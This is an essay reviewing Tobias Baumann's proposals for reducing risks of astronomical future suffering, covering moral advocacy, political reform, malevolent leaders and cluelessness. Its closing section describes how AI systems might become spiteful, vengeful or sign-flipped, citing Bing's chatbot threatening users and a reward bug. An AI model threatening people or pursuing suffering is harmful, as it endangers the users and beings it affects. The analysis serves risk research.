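# Tobias Baumann's "How can we reduce s-risks?": proposals for preventing suffering on an astronomical scale

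## What the essay asks and how it chooses its proposals

An s-risk, or suffering risk, is a risk that the future will contain vastly more suffering than has existed on Earth so far. Most writing about long-term catastrophe concerns human extinction. People who work on s-risks worry instead that civilisation will survive, perhaps settling other planets or building minds that can feel, and that huge numbers of beings will have terrible lives.

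In *A typology of s-risks* (2018), Tobias Baumann sorted s-risks by how the suffering would come about. Incidental s-risks are side effects of pursuing some other goal. For instance, an advanced AI system might run enormous numbers of simulations of sentient minds to predict how people behave, with no regard for what those minds experience. Agential s-risks involve someone causing harm on purpose. A sadistic dictator could do this with far better technology than any past dictator had. Natural s-risks arise without any agent causing them. If life is common in the universe, animals on countless planets may be starving and eating each other as they do on Earth. Baumann worries least about natural s-risks, since nobody has found life elsewhere and he sees little reason to expect a new natural source of suffering on that scale.

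Baumann trained as a mathematician, worked as a trader and then researched cooperative AI at University College London, according to the notes to Sentientism's podcast interview *S-Risks with Tobias Baumann*. He and Magnus Vinding founded the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS). CRS describes two lines of research in *About us*: developing ethical views that give special priority to reducing suffering, and working out what people who hold such views should do in practice. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) is a separate UK charity that focuses on s-risks from AI.

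Suffering-focused ethics is a family of moral views that prioritize preventing suffering over creating happiness or other goods. These views vary widely in how strict that priority is, as the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* explains. On the weaker versions, an act that adds suffering is acceptable only if it also produces a much greater amount of good. On the strictest, which include negative utilitarianism, no amount of good makes up for suffering that is intense enough. A milder related view, the Asymmetry, holds that creating a miserable life is bad while creating a happy one is at best neutral; someone can accept that and still care a great deal about making existing people happier. Classical utilitarians reject all these views and hold that a good chance of many wonderful lives can outweigh a small chance of many awful ones. Baumann told the Sentientism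 interviewer that he broadly holds a suffering-focused view but would not say that only suffering matters.

### Five groups of proposals

In January 2021 Baumann published *How can we reduce s-risks?*, a short essay on a practical question. These scenarios are abstract and speculative, so what can anyone do about them now? His answers fall into five groups, in this order:

- Improving values, by getting people to take more kinds of beings into moral account and by developing suffering-focused ethics.
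- Politics and governance, which covers polarisation, the standard of public debate, malevolent leaders, and laws that would still hold in space or among AI systems.
- Research on bargaining and on conflicts that escalate, above all those in which one side threatens to do terrible harm.
- Worst-case AI safety, meaning work to prevent AI outcomes with vast suffering. It includes surrogate goals, decoys that draw threats away from what an agent's designers care about.
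- Capacity building, meaning stronger people, knowledge and institutions for reducing suffering later.

Baumann included proposals that seemed promising enough in importance (how much is at stake), tractability (how much difference extra effort would make) and neglectedness (how few people already work on them). He left out anything that is too hard to influence or would probably backfire by causing controversy, such as trying to stop technological progress altogether. He also looked for common ground with people who hold other values, so much of the list would be worth doing even if s-risks turned out not to be a real danger.

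That last preference can conflict with neglectedness, because a measure that appeals to everybody tends to have supporters already. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of reducing political polarisation, which arguably reduces s-risks, but which many people already work on because they want better government. One more person working on it to prevent astronomical suffering may not add much. Baumann does not score any proposal on the three criteria, so readers cannot see how he weighed broad appeal against neglectedness.

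Baumann does not rank the groups, and says that a full evaluation is beyond the essay's scope. He does call the values of future decision-makers "arguably the most fundamental determinant" of how things will go, and later suggests that capacity building is perhaps the most important thing anyone can do. He doesn't give AI a special place either, writing that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did, "may or may not be an exceptionally important lever". CLR puts more weight on it, on the grounds that a sufficiently powerful AI system could fix its own goals in place for a very long time.

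### The case for giving s-risks priority

The essay opens by calling s-risks a plausible priority but barely defends that claim. Baumann defends it in his book *Avoiding the Worst* (2022). In *New book on s-risks*, he explained that he wrote the book because no single comprehensive introduction to the subject existed, and that he intended it mainly for longtermist effective altruists, people who use evidence and argument to find the best ways of helping others and who think the far future matters most. Part I of the book explains what s-risks are. Part II has a chapter each on whether to focus on the long-term future, on reducing suffering and on worst-case outcomes, and then covers cognitive biases. Part III discusses what to do, with chapters on risk factors, moral advocacy, politics, emerging technologies and long-term impact.

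Part II follows the argument that Baumann (2020) had made in *Arguments for and against a focus on s-risks*. It needs three premises.

Longtermism is the claim that people should focus on improving the long-term future. The argument is that suffering in the year 2500 is as bad as suffering today, and far more beings will probably live in the future than are alive now. The usual objection is that nobody can predictably influence events so far away. Baumann also worries that if the future is enormous, an enormous number of later decisions will shape it, proportionally reducing the influence of each decision made today, perhaps enough to cancel out the astronomical stakes. He still thinks present generations are in an unusual position, because they can affect later generations without being affected by them.

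The premise about suffering is partly moral and partly empirical. Someone who doesn't lean towards suffering-focused ethics could still accept it if the future looks grim enough, or if preventing misery is easier than creating joy. Optimists point out that few people want to cause harm, and that better technology makes it easier to get what one wants without hurting anyone. Pessimists point to factory farming, where technology and prosperity made things worse for animals, whose interests people ignored. By the Center on Long-Term Risk's figures, the meat industry killed at least 10 billion land animals a year from 1970 on, and about 70 billion a year by 2020, while human life improved on most measures.

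The essay's choice of proposals also depends, for the most part, on its focus on worst cases. Baumann uses a model with three futures: one without severe suffering, one with roughly today's amount, and one in which an s-risk comes true. Someone who accepts the premise thinks preventing the third matters most, even after allowing for its lower probability, because the gap between today's level of suffering and an astronomical level is so much wider than the gap between today's level and zero.

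Suppose, for illustration, that the typical future contains 1 unit of suffering and that a bad future, which has probability p, contains K units. The bad future's share of all expected suffering is then pK / (pK + 1 − p). Mat Rozas (2023), in *Review of the book*, reports 0.001 as the lowest probability Baumann would assign to s-risks. If p is 0.001 and K is a million, the bad future contributes 1,000 units in expectation and the typical one 0.999, so about 99.9% of expected suffering comes from a future with a 0.1% chance of happening. If the bad future is only a thousand times worse than the typical one, its share falls to about half.

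If the probability is instead one in a billion and the scale a trillion, the bad future still contributes 1,000 units, and its share is still about 99.9%. By this arithmetic, a wild story can count as much as a risk worth planning for, provided the story is bad enough. Philosophers use the term fanaticism for this problem, in which a tiny probability of something colossal outweighs a sure but modest good.

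In *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?* (2021), Baumann examines how far worst cases dominate expected suffering, and he is more skeptical than the numbers above might suggest. He proposes tests for dominance, such as whether the worst 1% of outcomes hold more than half of expected suffering. He sets aside the inequality that comes only from not knowing how big the universe is, and compares states the world might settle into, which differ in how powerful different values are, how well the main actors cooperate, and how advanced technology is. He doubts that expected suffering varies across these states by much more than six orders of magnitude (a factor of a million), so the K in the first example is already near the top of what he finds believable.

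Baumann suggests treating future suffering as a product of many independent factors, which gives a log-normal distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail of very bad outcomes. The share of expected suffering in the worst outcomes then depends on the distribution's spread, σ. The worst 1% of outcomes hold about 9% of expected suffering if σ = 1, about 37% if σ = 2, and about 75% if σ = 3. Nobody knows σ, and Baumann finds mixed evidence in other domains. A few terrible wars account for much of the death toll of war, but it is far from obvious that the worst crimes cause most of the harm from crime. He recommends that people spend a significant fraction of their resources on worst cases and the rest on other outcomes. He also notes that if nobody can do much about the very worst futures, it makes sense to work on milder ones whatever the distribution.

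### Rozas's objections

Rozas, of the University of Santiago de Compostela, admires the book and agrees with most of it. His review contains three main complaints.

Rozas finds Baumann's definition too restrictive, because it reserves the term s-risk for suffering that is astronomical and unprecedented. There is no clear point at which a bad future becomes an s-risk, and the rise of industrial animal farming does not qualify. Baumann accepts that exclusion, saying in a footnote to his typology that an s-risk has to exceed current suffering by several orders of magnitude, which animal farming by definition cannot. Rozas would rather count any possible future that may bring about substantial suffering. "Substantial" has no clear threshold either, but the broader definition changes what one can say about probability, as the 80,000 Hours profile *S-risks* shows. The organisation, which advises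 people on high-impact careers, thinks it very likely that the future will contain some suffering, potentially on a vast scale if there are many more individuals. It guesses that outcomes worse than human extinction are very unlikely, and much less likely than extinction itself. An estimate of "the probability of s-risks" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which of these it refers to.

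Rozas also objects to adding up total suffering. Suppose a universe is full of people whose lives are wonderful except for a very mild unpleasant sensation lasting a few minutes. With enough people, the total suffering is astronomical, so on Baumann's definition this near-paradise is a grave s-risk. One could look instead at average well-being or the number of lives that contain more bad than good, though Rozas concedes that these measures also have ugly implications. This objection seems to me the easiest of his to answer, because CRS already describes its priority as avoiding astronomical amounts of *intense* suffering, which excludes the mild sensation. CRS would still have to say how intense suffering must be to count.

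Fanaticism is a harder problem. Rozas says that Baumann overlooks it throughout the book while endorsing the expected-value reasoning that leads to it. This is a bit unfair to Baumann's wider position. He endorsed only moderate versions of all three premises, and in 2020 he had warned of the "fine line" between taking expected values seriously and falling for Pascalian reasoning, in which a large enough imagined stake justifies anything. But his warning didn't provide a rule for telling the two apart. Rozas admits that no good non-fanatical replacement for expected value exists. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, argue that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has some unpalatable property, which is a reason to doubt that a good replacement will be found.

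The Center for Reducing Suffering gives a different reply in *Non-Negligible*, arguing that the probabilities are not tiny. It says astronomical suffering could arise in many separate ways, through familiar mechanisms such as cruelty, indifference and animal life in the wild. Ten independent routes with a chance of one in 10,000 each would give a total chance of about one in 1,000. But the routes are not fully independent, because most of them depend on space settlement or artificial minds. If neither ever arrives, most of the routes are ruled out. The reply therefore suggests that one in a billion is much too low, but it doesn't establish a chance of one in 1,000.

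Rozas supports work on s-risks but rejects fanaticism. Because his definition includes smaller disasters, he can recommend working on the s-risks that are more likely to happen, even if they are less severe. This is a sensible way to avoid fanaticism, but anyone who takes it can no longer say that the scale of s-risks outweighs every other concern, and has to compare s-risk work with other good causes in the ordinary way.

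### Risk factors in place of scenarios

Even if everyone agreed on the probabilities, s-risks would still be hard to plan against. Any particular scenario sounds far-fetched and is probably wrong. Baumann said on the Future of Life Institute's podcast, in *Tobias Baumann on Artificial Sentience and Reducing the Risk of Astronomical Suffering*, that most s-risks are probably "unknown unknowns".

Baumann gets around this by borrowing an idea from disaster prevention. Bad local government, for example, makes earthquakes deadlier even though it doesn't cause them. His post *Risk factors for s-risks*, on the Center on Long-Term Risk's blog, names four conditions that would make s-risks more likely or more severe, whatever form they took.

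Advanced technology is the simplest risk factor, because nobody can create suffering on an astronomical scale without it. Settling space would multiply the number of sentient beings, and computers that can run detailed simulations might multiply it again.

Too little effort may go into preventing s-risks because people don't see the danger until it is too late to act, competitors in a race skimp on safety, or those in power know about the danger and don't care.

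If security and law enforcement were weak, nobody would be able to stop actors who want to do harm. Baumann also thinks strong military defences could be a bigger worry for s-risks than the attack-favouring weapons analysts usually fear, because if nobody can invade a ruler's territory, nobody can deter him from doing what he likes to the beings inside it.

Finally, polarisation makes compromise hard, including compromises that would prevent a lot of suffering with little sacrifice. It also makes conflicts more likely to escalate and raises the odds that some faction will want to hurt another out of hatred or revenge.

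Baumann guesses that a world with all four risk factors would be more than four times as bad as a world with just one, because a society can often make up for a single weakness. If technology is advanced and few people care about suffering, but politics still produces fair compromises, those few may be able to win cheap protections, much as farmed animals get better stunning before slaughter. Without fair compromises, they would win no protections.

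This is a guess for which Baumann offers no data, but it fits his suggestion that future suffering is a product of factors. If each of the four conditions doubled expected suffering, a world with all four would have sixteen times the expected suffering of a world with none, and eight times that of a world with one. Removing any one condition would halve the total, even if nobody knew which catastrophe was coming.

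The essay's proposals on values target indifference, those on politics target polarisation, and those on law target weak enforcement. Baumann mostly leaves one factor, technology, alone because his selection rule excludes trying to stop it. He wonders whether future capabilities could be spread widely enough that no single actor could cause an s-risk, but admits that it is hard to see how.

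## Changing values and political institutions under uncertainty

Baumann doesn't argue at length for his claim that the values of future decision-makers matter most. His reasoning is presumably that values determine how people use the abilities that technology and wealth give them. But even if values matter most, they may be very hard to change. Baumann therefore adds that whether advocacy is the best approach depends on how tractable social change is, whether values will lock in or keep drifting, and whether the work is urgent or can wait for later generations.

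Skeptics doubt that social change is tractable. Values may behave like an ecosystem, in which a push in one direction provokes a push back until the old balance returns. Or technology may be the main driver of social change. Perhaps slavery ended because industrialisation made it obsolete, and the abolitionists made little difference. Baumann, in *Arguments for and against moral advocacy*, replies that democracy, feminism and anti-racism spread at least partly through advocacy, and that values also influence technology, as when concern for animals speeds up the development of cultured meat. This doesn't settle the matter, because we can't know what would have happened without the abolitionists. His stronger argument is that advocates may not need to persuade most people, because a small minority that cares about suffering can often find easy ways to prevent a lot of it.

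If values keep drifting, whatever advocates achieve this century may be gone by 2500. Baumann answers that the people they persuade can still do something useful in the meantime, such as helping to shape advanced AI. This is a good answer, but it changes the argument for advocacy, which now depends on recruiting people for other projects. It no longer matters much whether the values of distant decision-makers are fundamental.

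The urgency of advocacy depends on when a lock-in might happen. Advocates have time to learn more first if it is centuries away, but hardly any time to change a whole society's values if it is only a few years away. Mass advocacy therefore looks best if lock-in is somewhere in between, and nobody knows whether it is. Baumann suggests influencing the values of the people who shape technology, a much smaller audience. He is otherwise "fairly agnostic" about whether advocacy does more good than working on technology directly.

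### Widening the moral circle

The main kind of advocacy in the essay is moral circle expansion, which means persuading people to give moral consideration to more kinds of beings. Animals can't vote, sue or go on strike, and artificial minds might not be able to either. When such beings suffer as a side effect of something profitable, which Baumann calls "voiceless" suffering, it stops only if somebody else objects. People who care about suffering in any species, and in artificial as well as biological minds, will object even in cases that no one has thought of yet.

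Baumann also thinks expanding the moral circle could backfire. Clumsy campaigning could provoke a lasting backlash, and severe conflict involving altruistic movements is a possible source of s-risks. In 2017 he was not very worried about this, because people who disagreed with the ideas rarely fought for the opposite. That is less true now. In 2024, Florida and Alabama banned the sale of cultured meat, which the essay gives as an example of moral circle work.

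Opposition could grow if people realise how much they might have to give up for a wider moral circle. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, review three recent books on the moral standing of animals and AI systems. They argue that all three endorse principles that invite a radical demotion of human interests, and then play this down by recommending fairly conservative policies. An advocate who does the same may win people's agreement but lose it when they are first asked to make a large sacrifice.

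Even a completely successful campaign to expand the moral circle could make things worse. Vinding's *Moral Circle Expansion Might Increase Future Suffering* (2018) argues that many people who care about a kind of being want more of them to exist. People who love wild animals usually want to preserve habitats, even though many animals in them suffer badly. People who care about digital minds might want to create as many happy ones as possible, and some of those minds could turn out miserable. A society that didn't care about digital minds might create fewer of them.

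A reader asked Baumann in 2021 how confident he was that moral circle expansion reduces s-risks. He replied that he was fairly optimistic about thoughtful forms of it, but much less sure about efforts such as funding the animal rights group PETA. He added that he didn't hold this view very strongly, despite having thought about it a lot, partly because other researchers were less optimistic. Rozas thinks Baumann is too cautious, because scenarios in which a wider moral circle backfires seem to him much less plausible than those in which it does a great deal of good.

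Rozas is probably right about the odds, but the severity of a backfire matters too. If backfire is ten times less likely than success but would do twenty times as much harm as success would do good, the campaign does harm in expectation. Vinding also puts the chance of backfire fairly low and considers moral circle expansion beneficial on the whole, so the three of them disagree more about how much care it needs than about whether to do it.

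Public opinion gives Vinding's worry mixed support. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis's *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (2026) reports a late-2024 survey of 1,099 American adults, sampled to match the census. In it, 66% supported a ban on developing sentient AI, up from 62% in 2023 and 58% in 2021. 17% believed that sentient AI already existed, and another 38% weren't sure. If people reacted to possible AI sentience mainly by wanting more happy digital minds, they would hardly support a ban on creating any. But the same respondents saw advanced AI as quite threatening, so many may want the ban for their own protection. A public afraid of AI might treat existing artificial minds very badly.

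### Why Baumann adds suffering-focused ethics

To address the danger of creating more beings, Baumann proposes developing and promoting suffering-focused ethics while widening the moral circle. Vinding also recommends doing both. Concern for human suffering alone leaves out most sentient beings, and a wide moral circle without a focus on suffering may still permit terrible suffering among the beings it includes.

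Vinding gives an example of how much suffering a seemingly strict moral rule could permit. The rule allows one day of the worst kind of suffering for every ten years of sublime happiness. If a civilisation settled space and created 10³⁰ beings who each lived for a hundred years, the rule would allow each of them ten such days, for a total of 10³¹ days, or more than 10²⁸ years. A rule that demanded 10¹⁵ times as much happiness per day of agony would still allow more than ten trillion years. These figures are upper limits, not forecasts, because a civilisation that cared about all its members would presumably try to keep suffering below them. Still, they are why Vinding considers advocacy of suffering-focused values more robust than advocacy of a wider moral circle alone.

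Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has argued that spreading one's values is often zero-sum, because when one group promotes its values, others promote theirs, and everybody spends effort for no net change. Baumann replies that values are almost never exact opposites, since nobody wants to minimise total welfare. He also distinguishes simply promoting a conclusion from encouraging moral reflection, which gives people arguments on both sides and which everyone has reason to welcome.

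This reply works well for expanding the moral circle but less well for suffering-focused ethics, because people who disagree about the latter often want incompatible futures. A classical utilitarian may want to fill the galaxy with happy people even if some of them will suffer horribly, while a strict suffering-focused thinker wants to prevent this, so support gained by one is a loss for the other. Both would still prefer a settled galaxy with less cruelty, so they could agree on safeguards to reduce it. Advocates who put those safeguards first would avoid most of the zero-sum contest.

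### From political reform to fewer s-risks

One advantage of political reform is that it doesn't require settling population ethics first. In a post on improving democracy, Baumann (2020) suggests aiming at something like "how well is society working in 2100", reasoning that a well-functioning society will cope better with problems nobody can foresee.

Among ways to reduce polarisation, Baumann mentions voting reform, public service broadcasting, compulsory voting and citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people hear evidence and deliberate on a policy question. He would also like stronger norms for debate. Most democracies have a norm against physically attacking opponents, but none that requires people to describe their opponents' views fairly or to check facts before asserting them. Rozas reports that Baumann's 2022 book also favours gradually replacing presidential systems with parliamentary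 ones, because this might make conflict and instability less likely.

The parliamentary proposal is concrete enough to follow all the way to an s-risk:

1. A country replaces its presidential system with a parliamentary one.
2. Parties have to share power more often, so losing an election becomes less disastrous and rivals have less reason to fight to the end.
3. Politics stays calmer until technology makes astronomical suffering possible.
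4. Leaders at that point compromise instead of escalating, and the people who care about suffering get some of the protections they ask for.

Every step after the constitutional change depends on parliamentary systems producing calmer politics, and the evidence that they do is mixed. In support, Neilson (2025), in *Global, national and societal initiatives directed at reversing democracy's current tribulations*, quotes the political scientist Juan Linz, who held that presidential government's winner-take-all rule tends to make democratic politics zero-sum. Feltis (2026), in *Beyond the presidency*, argues that parliamentary democracies have withstood the recent rise of populism far better than presidential ones.

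However, the chapter *Democratic Design and the Twin Contemporary Challenges* distinguishes six types of democracy, formed by combining a presidential, parliamentary or semi-presidential system with either two dominant parties or many. It finds that the loss of the political centre occurs in all six. Hungary had a parliamentary system when Viktor Orbán's party won two thirds of the seats in 2010 and used that majority to write a new constitution within about a year. Britain's parliamentary system often gives one party full control with well under half the vote.

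Comparisons between countries are also hard to interpret, since countries that adopted parliamentary government differ from the rest in wealth, history and much else. The evidence probably supports a modest benefit, perhaps only where the voting system forces parties to share power. But experts disagree about voting systems too. For example, a volume on American electoral reform edited by Diamond, Foley and Pildes includes both a chapter on proportional representation and one called "Why Proportional Representation Could Make Things Worse".

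Changing a country's constitution is also hard. Baumann notes that those in power usually benefit from the existing rules, and that Britain still elects its parliament by first-past-the-post after centuries of debate about voting reform. He thinks outsiders might still contribute, because many people in these debates choose a favourite voting method and then cherry-pick arguments for it.

In a footnote, he also raises a doubt about the final step. A government that responds effectively to a crisis acts on average values, and most people's values leave out most sentient beings. Denmark has a parliamentary system, proportional representation and a long habit of compromise, but it raises several times as many pigs as it has people. Better politics may do a lot for beings voters already care about and very little for the rest, so political reform complements moral advocacy but is a poor replacement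 for it.

### Space and the spread of dangerous capabilities

Baumann describes space as a "free-for-all" and fears that rival settlers will end up in severe conflict. "Free-for-all" is a little overstated, because the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from claiming territory in space or putting nuclear weapons in orbit. But its drafters were not planning for settlement by billions of people or machines, and Baumann wants a long-term framework in place before that becomes feasible. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that civilisations will find it very hard to coordinate on preventing suffering, or on anything else, once they are astronomical distances apart, which is a reason to act early. Rules for space therefore pass the urgency test better than most of the essay's proposals, at least if large-scale settlement is coming.

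Baumann has no concrete plan for spreading future capabilities so that no single actor can cause an s-risk, and just giving more people the technology would make matters worse. If ten actors can each cause a catastrophe alone, and each has an independent 1% chance of doing so, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 10%. If two of them must act together, the chance falls to about 0.4%. The risk falls because the capability is split into parts that are harmless alone, much as a bank vault may need two keys. No one knows how to split up, for example, the ability to run vast numbers of suffering digital minds, when software is so easy to copy.

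### The cluelessness objection

All of these proposals face the objection that nobody can tell whether they would do good or harm in the long run. Philosophers call this problem cluelessness, and it is worse than ordinary uncertainty, where unknown effects can cancel out. For example, holding a door open for a stranger might delay her just enough to cause a car crash, but it might equally well prevent one, so the possibility of a crash is no reason not to hold the door.

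There are serious reasons for and against interventions meant to reduce s-risks, and no good way to weigh them. A campaign for the welfare of AI systems might make people kinder to artificial minds, but it might also lead people to create trillions more of them or provoke a movement hostile to the idea. The size of each effect depends on technology, institutions and beliefs that don't exist yet, and a small change in one's guesses can determine whether the campaign looks good or bad. We also can't count on small improvements to compound over the centuries, because unpredictable events could stop or reverse the process. If this is right, someone who wants to reduce s-risks has no more reason to fund the campaign than to oppose it.

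When asked in an online question-and-answer session for the most likely reason that s-risks might not be worth working on, Baumann answered that they may be too unlikely, or too far in the future for anyone to do anything about them now.

Anthony DiGiovanni, who wrote the Center on Long-Term Risk's 2023 guide, replies that some states of the world last for a very long time. If the world is likely to enter one of them fairly soon, and some are much more prone to s-risks than others, then it is enough to predict which actions make the safer ones more likely, without forecasting the distant future in detail. DiGiovanni admits that it may be very hard to tell which states are more dangerous, or to stop the world from drifting gradually into a bad one. The reply therefore shortens the period that has to be forecast but doesn't remove the difficulty. It works best for plainly terrible states, such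 as permanent rule by an AI system whose goals motivate it to create suffering, and is not much help in comparing futures with wide and narrow moral circles.

Vinding (2022), in *Radical uncertainty about outcomes need not imply (similarly) radical uncertainty about strategies*, argues that we can identify useful strategies even when we can't predict outcomes. A chess player can't predict the board thirty moves ahead, but knows that it is bad to lose pieces for nothing. Politicians, athletes and engineers also have useful rules of thumb for situations they can't predict. Vinding accepts that uncertainty about strategies grows when the aim is to help all sentient beings over vast stretches of time, but thinks it plausibly remains smaller than uncertainty about outcomes. He suggests building up the movement, promoting concern for suffering and promoting cooperation.

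The chess analogy is flawed because players have learned which habits win from millions of finished games. No one has observed how the long-term future turns out, and the Center for Reducing Suffering itself lists the lack of reliable feedback among its main obstacles. Even if Vinding is right that strategic uncertainty is smaller than uncertainty about outcomes, it could still be large enough to leave someone unsure whether a given campaign helps. The argument is most convincing for cooperation, because people with many different aims have learned from long experience that destructive conflict usually leaves them worse off.

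Another response to uncertainty is to leave future altruists better knowledge, more allies and more money, because people alive just before a dangerous technology arrives can see risks that are invisible today. This capacity building needs much less foresight than the other proposals, but today's altruists still have to guess which resources will help their successors prevent suffering and won't end up with people who would misuse them.

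Capacity building also needs time, which conflicts with DiGiovanni's reply. Steering between lasting states is most feasible if one of them is close, whereas capacity building is most useful if they are all far away. Someone who doesn't know which is true can do some of each. Together, the replies refute the claim that no action is ever better than another, and they give good reasons to avoid obviously terrible lock-ins, to cooperate and to keep learning. But they don't show that moral circle expansion or parliamentary reform reduces s-risks on balance, so cluelessness remains an unresolved objection to both.

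### Capacity building at CRS

CRS compares its strategy to patient philanthropy, in which donors invest money now to spend it later. It wants future suffering reducers to inherit a stable movement with good ideas, useful contacts and healthy social norms, and it warns against focusing only on the movement's size. In December 2025 it updated its theory of change, a chart of how its activities should lead to less suffering. Each arrow in the chart has a confidence level and a list of assumptions. The confidence levels are a sensible response to cluelessness because they let outsiders see which steps CRS finds doubtful.

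According to *CRS Fundraiser 2025* (2025), the Center for Reducing Suffering relies entirely on individual donors and set out to raise $200,000 for 2026. The first $100,000 would keep key staff, and the full sum would support the equivalent of three full-time people. Its plans for 2026 included a second round of its introductory fellowship on s-risks, more research, regular meet-ups and a new book by Vinding. It had also started a weekly newsletter.

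CRS is agnostic about whether, when and in what form powerful AI will emerge, so it avoids building all its work around one forecast that could prove wrong. But if AI locks in the world's values within a few years, people now taking an introductory course will have had little time to influence anything. Baumann conceded in 2020 that someone who expects transformative AI soon could reasonably prefer to work on it directly, and AI has advanced a great deal since then.

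CRS has also tried to turn its remote goal into something people can work on day to day. Ajantaival (2025), in *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction*, points out that preventing s-risks is abstract, endless and unrewarding, because even complete success might produce no visible result. He proposes "positive proxies", intermediate goals such as building cooperation, safeguards against malevolence, or concern for suffering. A good proxy should motivate people, appeal to those with other priorities, and make progress measurable.

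Ajantaival's proxies do well on motivation and broad appeal but less well on measurement. One of them is "optimally inclusive moral concern". The word "optimally" allows that widening the circle of concern could backfire, but he doesn't explain how anyone would know when concern had reached the optimum. He offers no metric for the other proxies either, and says there is no clear consensus on which are the most promising.

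## Malevolent leaders and malicious AI systems

Baumann writes that polarisation and totalitarian rule are especially worrying when political leaders have malevolent personalities. Past totalitarian regimes covered only part of the world and did not last, but he thinks a stable global dictatorship may become possible. If a cruel ruler locked in his power worldwide, no election, rebellion or foreign army could remove him.

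The argument comes from an article he wrote with David Althaus. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, use "malevolence" for high levels of four traits, which psychologists call the Dark Tetrad:

- Machiavellianism: manipulating and deceiving people for one's own ends, with no regard for morality.
- Narcissism: an inflated sense of one's own importance and a craving for admiration.
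- Psychopathy: boldness, callousness and impulsiveness, with little empathy or guilt.
- Sadism: taking pleasure in other people's pain.

These traits tend to go together, and they vary in degree. Many people flatter their boss or enjoy a politician's embarrassing mishap, but Althaus and Baumann worry about the few who would enjoy watching torture, or who would kill old friends to stay in power.

### Winning power and keeping it

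Such people are rare, but many of them badly want power. Narcissism and Machiavellianism often come with an obsession with status, and a willingness to lie and betray may help someone gain power. Althaus and Baumann cite research suggesting that people with malevolent traits may be overrepresented among business, military and political leaders. Their main examples are Hitler, Mao and Stalin, who combined enormous power with personal cruelty. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims.

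It is less clear how much of the harm came from their personalities. Political instability and extremist ideology may explain both why these men rose to power and why so many people died. Historians may also look harder for signs of cruelty in rulers whose policies killed millions. Althaus and Baumann reply that Mikhail Gorbachev and Lee Kuan Yew also rose within fairly autocratic systems but did relatively good things with their power. A few hand-picked examples can't settle this, but a dictator's personality probably makes some difference, since little else restrains him.

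A present-day dictator needs soldiers and officials who may desert him, and he eventually dies. Althaus and Baumann imagine Hitler or Stalin with an obedient, highly advanced AI system and a way of uploading his mind to a computer. The AI could replace his soldiers and officials, the upload could live indefinitely, and nobody would be left to keep his sadism in check. Uploading may not be necessary, since an AI system could keep enforcing his orders after his death.

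A ruler could also be dangerous without being a sadist. A later essay, *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, suggests that the worst futures may come from fanatics misusing AI that does exactly what its user intends, because fanatics may still endorse their values after careful reflection. It recommends controlling access to computing power, improving information security and preventing coups carried out with AI, measures that have the advantage of not requiring anyone to be diagnosed.

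### Tests that are hard to fake

Althaus and Baumann's most distinctive proposal requires diagnosing malevolence. Psychologists mostly measure dark traits with interviews and questionnaires, and a clever person can lie in both. People who get a diagnosis have usually committed a crime or run into serious trouble, so they are probably not the most dangerous. A callous, manipulative person with good self-control may never be noticed. *Reimagining malevolence* similarly argues that current tests pick out the most visibly harmful people and may miss those who do more damage over time.

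Althaus and Baumann therefore want measures of malevolence that are hard to manipulate. Former colleagues could rate a candidate, though the candidate may have charmed or bribed them. Brain scans might one day detect whether someone feels pleasure at the sight of another person in pain. But to develop such a scan, researchers would need to study people known to be malevolent, who are mostly those who got caught.

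Governments and companies could use these tests when choosing heads of government or chief executives. AI developers could use them on the people whose feedback shapes a very powerful system. Althaus and Baumann would also like to screen the first people to be uploaded, if mind uploading ever becomes possible. If genetic enhancement ever becomes possible, they would like to select against malevolent traits in embryos, though they urge extreme caution about this.

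These proposals face serious objections. A government could brand its opponents psychopaths. People who have done nothing wrong could lose a career over traits they were born with. And even a good test would make many mistakes, because highly malevolent people are rare. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 candidates are highly malevolent, and that a test catches 9 of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would flag about 59 people, of whom about 50 are harmless.

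Althaus and Baumann answer that people already accept intrusive checks for the most sensitive jobs, such as interviews with former spouses for a top-secret clearance. This answer works well for appointed posts, where a 15% chance that someone is a sadist may be reason enough to keep him away from nuclear weapons, though not to call him a sadist in public. The answer works less well for elections, because voters make the choice and some of them like ruthless leaders.

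The alternative is to make it harder for such people to win power, or to do much with it. But as Althaus and Baumann admit, democracy and the separation of powers already exist largely for that purpose, and many people work on defending them. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from malevolent actors* says the problem could be among the best to work on, but that the organisation knows of fewer good opportunities there than in its top priority areas.

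### How an AI could come to want suffering

Baumann suggests in the essay that similar concerns could apply to AI systems, if it makes sense to ascribe such tendencies to them. An AI would be indifferent to suffering under most goals it might have, so one that actively seeks suffering needs a special explanation. Besides conflict between AI systems, DiGiovanni describes three such explanations in the Center on Long-Term Risk's 2023 guide.

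Training might reward spite. If an AI is rewarded for beating rivals, it can earn reward by hurting them as well as by helping itself. In a constant-sum game, where the players' scores always add up to the same total, the two are equivalent. An AI might learn to value other agents' losses and continue to value them when it gains nothing from them. DiGiovanni compares this to the evolution of malevolent traits in humans. Staff at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) have investigated whether training on constant-sum games makes models spiteful more generally, but had not published the work when CLR's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* appeared.

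An AI might also pick up vengefulness from human writing. Most people think wrongdoers deserve to suffer, often beyond what deterrence requires, and language models learn from text full of this idea. DiGiovanni's example is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which briefly threatened its users in 2023. Those threats were empty, but a powerful system with the same tendency could carry out its threats.

Another possibility is a "near miss", in which designers almost succeed in giving an AI good values. For example, they might mean to reward it for reducing suffering but get the sign wrong, so that it tries to increase suffering. The same mistake in an AI that only cares about making paperclips would make it minimise paperclips, which gives it no reason to torture anyone. In 2019, OpenAI reported a harmless case in which researchers meant to train a language model to avoid outputs that people rated badly,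 but a bug made it maximise them. DiGiovanni notes that moral circle expansion could make a near miss worse, because an AI trained to care about more kinds of beings would have more victims if its goal were reversed.

### Worst-case AI safety and ordinary alignment

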